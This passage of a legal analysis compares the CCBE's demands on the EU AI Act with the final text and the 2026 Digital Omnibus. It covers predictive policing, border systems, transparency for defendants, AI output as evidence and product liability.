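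Suppose a 23-year-old man lives in a poor district, has debts and has changed address four times. From these details alone, software calculates a high risk that he will commit burglary, and the police start visiting him, although no evidence links him to any burglary. The ban covers this use. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give a similar example of police predicting terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

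Now suppose that someone has broken into a shop. The police find the man's fingerprints on the inside of the broken window and stolen goods in his flat, so a detective already suspects him before looking at the same score. Article 5(1)(d) exempts from its ban systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. The score would then be lawful under the Act, but the system would always be high-risk because it profiles people.

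The facts must come before the score. A detective who starts with the score and looks for facts to fit it cannot rely on the exemption. Even when the exemption applies, the fingerprints do not improve the score, which is still based on the man's age, address and debts. If the data behind the score are biased, it gives the detective a biased reason to feel more certain. The Act addresses the CCBE's objection about the presumption of innocence better than those about bias and group statistics.

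Annex III point 6 covers most of what the CCBE wanted to exclude. It lists assessments of the risk of offending or reoffending that do "not solely" rely on profiling, along with assessments of past criminal behaviour and profiling during investigations. A parole tool that combines a prisoner's background with the offence and later conduct in prison would normally fall under point 6. If a judge uses a comparable tool for sentencing, point 8 may apply. In both cases, the Act allows the tool, subject to the high-risk rules.

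The ban also does not cover predictions about places, as EDRi (2024) and other groups complained in an open letter on the guidelines. Software that marks a street as a likely burglary site does not assess an individual, but the difference may be small for residents if the police stop more of them as a result. Parliament's reference to administrative offences disappeared too. The CCBE linked to the joint statement again in its September 2025 reply to the Commission.

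### Borders and social benefits

In its newsletter, the CCBE called for a "ban or moratorium" on automated technologies in migration and border control until they had been independently assessed against international human rights standards. Its 2021 paper gave facial recognition, profiling and predictive tools as examples, including their use in forced returns. The CCBE saw risks to privacy, equal treatment and the right to seek asylum, made worse by the power imbalance between migrants and states.

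Neither mandate contained a moratorium. The negotiators argued over which border systems should be on the high-risk list. Parliament wanted to add systems that identify people at borders and systems that forecast migration. The Council wanted to remove systems that check whether travel documents are authentic. In October 2023 the Council presidency suggested adding the identification systems but not the forecasting systems, because it said the effect of forecasts on fundamental rights "appears to be negligible". A forecast alone does have a negligible effect, but a government could use it to decide where to send border guards.

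The final version of point 7 covers polygraphs and similar tools, assessments of the risk a traveller poses, help with asylum, visa and residence applications, and the identification of people, except for checks of travel documents. Providers assess the compliance of these systems themselves, so the Act lacks the independent assessment that was central to the CCBE's request. The EU's large migration and police databases have until the end of 2030 to make their existing AI components comply. *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI* connects criticism of the Digital Omnibus with earlier warnings about the Act's treatment of migration. The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties for police and border systems to December 2027, as it did for courts.

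The CCBE asked for limits on AI that obstructs access to social benefits, but did not specify which uses to prohibit. It mentioned the profiling of unemployed people in several countries and discrimination against disabled people. It also asked the EU institutions to involve minorities and people at risk of exclusion in making AI policy.

Both the proposal and the final Act list systems that decide eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, in point 5 of Annex III. The ban on social scoring may cover the worst cases, such as an office cutting a family's allowance because of data from an unrelated part of their lives. In their letter, EDRi and the other groups asked the Commission to limit what counts as related data, and cited the use of postcodes in the Dutch child welfare scandal.

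Parliament added a further safeguard by requiring public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using most high-risk systems. The Council's mandate had no such duty. By November 2023 the presidency thought some version of it "absolutely necessary" for a deal, and proposed one that the Council of the EU described as "relatively light and easy to comply with". Public bodies carry out the assessment themselves, so it is not an independent check either.

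### Stricter national rules

The CCBE had asked for an express statement that member states may adopt stricter rules for justice, and the final text includes one only for biometric identification. Article 5(5) lets states pass more restrictive laws on remote biometric identification, and Article 26(10) does the same for identification from recorded footage. A government that wants a complete ban on live identification by police can achieve it by not passing the law that would permit it.

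The law is less clear on everything else. Smuha notes that the final Act still allows states to restrict AI only where the Act explicitly authorises it. However, the headings of points 6 and 7 of Annex III cover police and border systems only in so far as EU or national law permits their use. A state that bans risk scores in parole hearings could reasonably argue that the Act leaves this choice to national law.

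Point 8, on courts, has no such words in its heading. A national ban on AI-drafted judgments would have to rely on the more general principle that classifying a use as high-risk does not make it lawful under other rules, such as those on court procedure. That argument may well succeed, but the express statement the CCBE wanted would have made it unnecessary. A justice ministry that is unsure whether it can ban a tool can often choose not to buy it for the courts.

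## Transparency, evidence and redress

The CCBE treats transparency as part of the right to a fair trial, because the defence can contest an AI tool's output only if it knows about the tool and can examine it. In its considerations on the legal aspects of AI, the CCBE (2020) explained that in a normal trial the parties supply the facts, evidence and arguments, each side answers the other's material, and the judge decides on that basis. If the judge appoints a technical expert, the parties can discuss the expert's work before the judgment, but they have no such opportunity if the judge privately consults an AI tool while deliberating.

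The CCBE thought that even a search tool could cause problems. The designer has to balance showing few irrelevant results against missing few relevant ones. If the tool misses the one precedent that would have helped a party, that party unknowingly loses the chance to use it in argument.

The CCBE also worried about unequal resources. A prosecution office that can analyse huge data sets has a significant advantage over a defence lawyer who cannot. The CCBE repeated this point in the 2021 paper and later asked for "electronic equality of arms" in digital justice systems (CCBE, 2024). Transparency solves only part of this problem. A lawyer who gets access to a police tool still needs an expert to test it and the money to pay one, and the 2021 paper did not ask for either.

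### What the CCBE asked for

In the 2021 paper, the CCBE wanted parties and their lawyers to have access to any AI tool whose data or output might influence a decision, and to be able to assess its characteristics, the data it used and the relevance of its results. It wanted Article 13, on the transparency of high-risk systems, to state that AI in the justice system must not obstruct a fair trial or violate the rights of the defence. It also argued that courts should disregard output that nobody can adequately explain, or that leaves room for doubt. Finally, it wanted to delete an exception in Article 52 of the draft, under which people need not be told that they are dealing with an AI system if the law authorises its use against crime.

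Access to the tool can conflict with the developer's trade secrets. The CCBE acknowledged this in 2020 and suggested independent expert scrutiny, with published results, especially for systems intended for public use. The 2021 paper did not return to the problem. The EU Court of Justice addressed a similar conflict in 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a credit check. It held that a company that withholds information as a trade secret may have to give it to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person affected can see. That ruling concerned the GDPR, which does not govern criminal investigations.

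The CCBE would allow courts to use machine-learning software only if someone can verify how the machine reached its result and separate that result from the judge's own thinking. Read strictly, this condition excludes large language models, because nobody can fully trace how they produce an answer. A better test might be whether someone can check the answer independently. A judge can confirm that a cited judgment exists and supports the point without knowing how the software found it. Nobody can check a score for someone's risk of reoffending this way, so the case for demanding an explanation is much stronger there.

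### What a defendant can find out

Suppose police investigating invoice fraud run software over bank and telephone records, and it flags a bookkeeper as a probable member of the group behind the fraud. The police arrest her because of the flag and some suspicious payments, and a prosecutor charges her. The software profiles people during an investigation, so it is a high-risk system under point 6 of Annex III, and this example assumes that the high-risk duties already apply.

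Article 13 requires the provider to give the police instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The bookkeeper receives nothing, because the article is meant to help the deployer understand the system. It lacks the fair-trial clause the CCBE wanted, but it ensures that a useful document exists, which her lawyer can request under the rules of criminal procedure. EU law gives defendants access to the material evidence in the authorities' possession, with some exceptions. The lawyer may have to persuade a court that the instructions qualify as material evidence.

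Article 27 requires the police to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how humans will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then send the results to the supervisory authority. The article gives the bookkeeper no right to see the assessment, which deals with groups rather than with her individually.

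Article 49 requires providers and public authorities to register high-risk systems in an EU database. Anyone can look up a system for courts, but police, migration and border systems go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. Entries in that section omit the description of the system's data and operating logic and the summary of the Article 27 assessment. The bookkeeper's lawyer therefore cannot learn from the register that the police have the software. In this respect the final Act is less open than the proposal, which put these systems in a public database and withheld only their instructions for use.

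Article 50, the successor to Article 52 of the draft, mainly covers people who interact with AI or see content it has made. The bookkeeper never interacted with the software, so the article does not help her. If the police had used an undercover chatbot to talk to her, the exception the CCBE opposed would have applied. The legislators kept that exception and added only a requirement for appropriate safeguards for third parties' rights.

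Deleting the exception would have forced an undercover chatbot to identify itself, which would defeat its purpose. The EU's data protection authorities, whose opinion the CCBE cited, also thought the exception too broad, but wanted to distinguish preventing and detecting crime from investigating and prosecuting it. A duty to tell the defence afterwards would have met the CCBE's concern about trials and hindered the police much less than deletion.

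Article 86, which had no equivalent in the proposal, gives the bookkeeper her best chance. It lets a person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. An arrest should qualify. However, EU or national law can restrict the right, and an explanation does not include access to the model or its data. The right also concerns decisions by the deployer, here the police, so it may not cover the prosecutor's decision to charge her.

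Article 26(11) also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. For police use, it refers to the data protection directive for law enforcement, which allows states to delay or withhold information to protect an investigation. The bookkeeper may therefore not know there is anything to ask about. If she suspects a breach, she can complain to the supervisory authority under Article 85, but that authority cannot decide what the criminal court does with the flag.

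Recital 59 acknowledges that people under investigation can find it hard to obtain meaningful information about police AI and to challenge its results in court. This is very close to the CCBE's argument, but a recital does not create a new right for the defence.

### AI output as evidence

In the summary of its 2021 paper, the CCBE said that courts should not treat AI output, by itself, as evidence. In the chapter on policing, it made the much stronger claim that courts should not admit the output of police AI at all and should remove it from the file.

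Under the weaker claim, the prosecutor could mention the flag against the bookkeeper if the bank records and a human analyst supported it. Under the stronger claim, the prosecutor could not mention the flag even with that support. The prosecutor could presumably still use the bank records, although the paper does not discuss evidence that the police find with the help of AI.

The weaker claim is easy to defend, since a court should want to know what lies behind a computer's conclusion. The stronger one has awkward results, because it would exclude an automatic transcript of an intercepted call even if both sides accepted its accuracy. It could also exclude output that helps the accused, for example by pointing to another suspect. If the court removes the flag from the file, the defence may find it harder to show that the investigation began with a biased tool. The CCBE argued that a fair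 trial starts with a fair investigation, which is a reason to keep a record of the flag even if the court cannot use it to convict.

In September 2025 the CCBE applied the strict approach to a smaller group of systems, namely predictive policing tools and tools that predict reoffending. It wrote that their outputs are "not reliable evidence of actual or prospective criminal activity". In its view, these outputs should never justify an arrest, let alone appear in criminal proceedings. It cited technical barriers to scrutiny, such as neural networks, and commercial ones, such as proprietary technology.

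Elsewhere in the same reply, the CCBE relied on ordinary trial methods to deal with some of the risks of AI in evidence. It did not consider an AI-written expert report high-risk when a party used it to prove a patent infringement, because the opposing lawyer would examine the report and the court would treat it with the usual scepticism. It took a similar view of a witness whose memory changes after an AI system invents facts during private preparation. It called that example "concerning", but wrote that witnesses have always misremembered things and that questioning can help. It was less sure about AI transcription and translation of testimony in an arbitration, because an error could enter the official record.

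These answers come closer to the weaker claim of 2021, and they depend on someone knowing what to question. A witness who has unknowingly formed a false memory will sound sincere, and the other side may have no reason to ask about a chatbot.

The Act adopts neither claim. It is mainly a product safety law, based on the EU's power to harmonise the single market. A different treaty provision lets the EU set minimum rules on criminal evidence, but only by directive and only as far as cooperation between national courts requires. A ban on police AI evidence would therefore have been out of place in the Act. Its closest provision is the duty to delete facial recognition results when a court refuses authorisation.

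National law therefore decides most questions of admissibility. A system that complies with the Act can still produce inadmissible evidence, and a breach of the Act does not automatically exclude the system's output. EU law sets some limits. In its 2024 *EncroChat* judgment, on evidence that German prosecutors had obtained from France, the EU Court of Justice held that a criminal court must disregard evidence if the accused cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a decisive influence on the findings of fact. A defence lawyer could argue that this rule excludes an unexplained AI result. The argument is promising if the result is central to the case, but weak if the police only used it to decide where to look.

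### Liability

The CCBE regretted that the proposal did not cover compensation. It feared that consumers would end up bearing the risks unless these were distributed fairly. In the newsletter that announced the 2021 paper, the CCBE (2021) quoted Novák as saying that liability "still awaits detailed discussion". In the paper, the CCBE lists seven issues for legislators and asks for specific rules on AI rather than changes to the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which makes producers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault.

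Two months later, the CCBE (2021) responded to a Commission consultation on liability. The Commission offered three options for the directive: leave it unchanged, set rules for products that incorporate digital content, or extend it to software sold separately. The CCBE ranked leaving it unchanged last. The Commission also asked whom consumers should claim against when they buy a defective product through an online marketplace and no producer or importer is based in the EU. The CCBE answered that they should claim against the seller.

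In September 2022 the Commission proposed a revision of the Product Liability Directive and a new AI Liability Directive, which would have covered claims based on fault. The Law Library, which represents Irish barristers, said in its *Submission to Department of Enterprise Trade Employment re AI Liability Directive* that the new directive dealt with the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and the burden of proof. Courts could have ordered disclosure and, if a defendant refused, presumed a breach of the relevant duty of care. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

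The revision became Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and addresses most of the CCBE's list.

| Issue on the CCBE's list | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|
| What counts as a product | Software, including AI, whether sold separately or in a device |
| Unpredictable behaviour | Courts consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective |
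| Who is liable | The manufacturer; if it is outside the EU, also the importer, its EU representative or, failing these, a fulfilment company; in some cases the seller or online platform |
| Defences | A manufacturer cannot rely on the defect having appeared after sale if software under its control caused it |
| Damage and victims | Death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data; only individuals can claim |
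| Proof | Courts can order disclosure, and can presume a defect or causal link if complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely |
| Compulsory insurance | No requirement |

This helps someone injured by a defective robot but does little for the bookkeeper. Wrongful arrest, discrimination and breach of privacy are not by themselves grounds for a claim under the directive. She would have to rely on data protection law or national rules on state liability, and prove her case without the help the AI Liability Directive might have given her.

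### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission intended the Digital Omnibus on AI to make the Act easier to apply. In its comments of March 2026, the CCBE complained that the consultation deadlines were too short for an organisation that has to consult its members. It also shared other groups' criticism that the Commission had not assessed the impact.

The CCBE objected mainly to the Commission's plan to drop a registration duty. Under the 2024 Act, a provider that uses the Article 6(3) exemption must still register its system. The Commission considered this a disproportionate burden for systems that were not high-risk. The CCBE replied that a tool for sorting documents or setting priorities can influence how a court sees the evidence and when it decides, even if the provider calls the tool procedural. It described registration as "a foundational and necessary condition" for judicial scrutiny.

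The legislators kept the registration duty, as the CCBE had asked. Lawyers can therefore look up the entries for court tools. Entries for police tools remain in the closed section, and the 2024 Act does not require them to include the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption. The legislators also restored the condition that providers may process sensitive personal data to correct bias only where strictly necessary, as the CCBE had also requested.

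The CCBE was less successful on AI literacy. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Commission thought a uniform duty did not suit such different organisations, and wanted the member states and itself to encourage training instead. The CCBE supported public training programmes but wanted to keep the duty, because deployers include courts, whose staff need to know a tool's limitations. The adopted amendment weakened the duty, and Article 4 no longer requires organisations to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Article 26 still requires competent and trained people to oversee high-risk systems, but it does not cover a judge who uses an ordinary chatbot for background reading.

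The Commission wanted to postpone the high-risk duties because the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance were late and many member states had not set up the necessary authorities. The CCBE said it understood these reasons, but pointed out that courts and police were already using AI. It warned that weaker registration and a later start could together create a "regulatory vacuum". It supported the data protection authorities' suggestion to keep the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

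The Commission had wanted to link the start of the Annex III duties to the availability of standards, with a final deadline. The legislators chose a fixed date instead and moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, with no earlier date for Article 13. Article 86 will probably have little effect before then either, because it depends on the postponed rules that classify systems as high-risk. For systems that public authorities already use by 2 December 2027 and do not significantly change, the deadline is 2 August 2030. If the police bought the fraud software in 2026, the bookkeeper's lawyer could face a trial in 2029 without the instructions for use that Article 13 requires.
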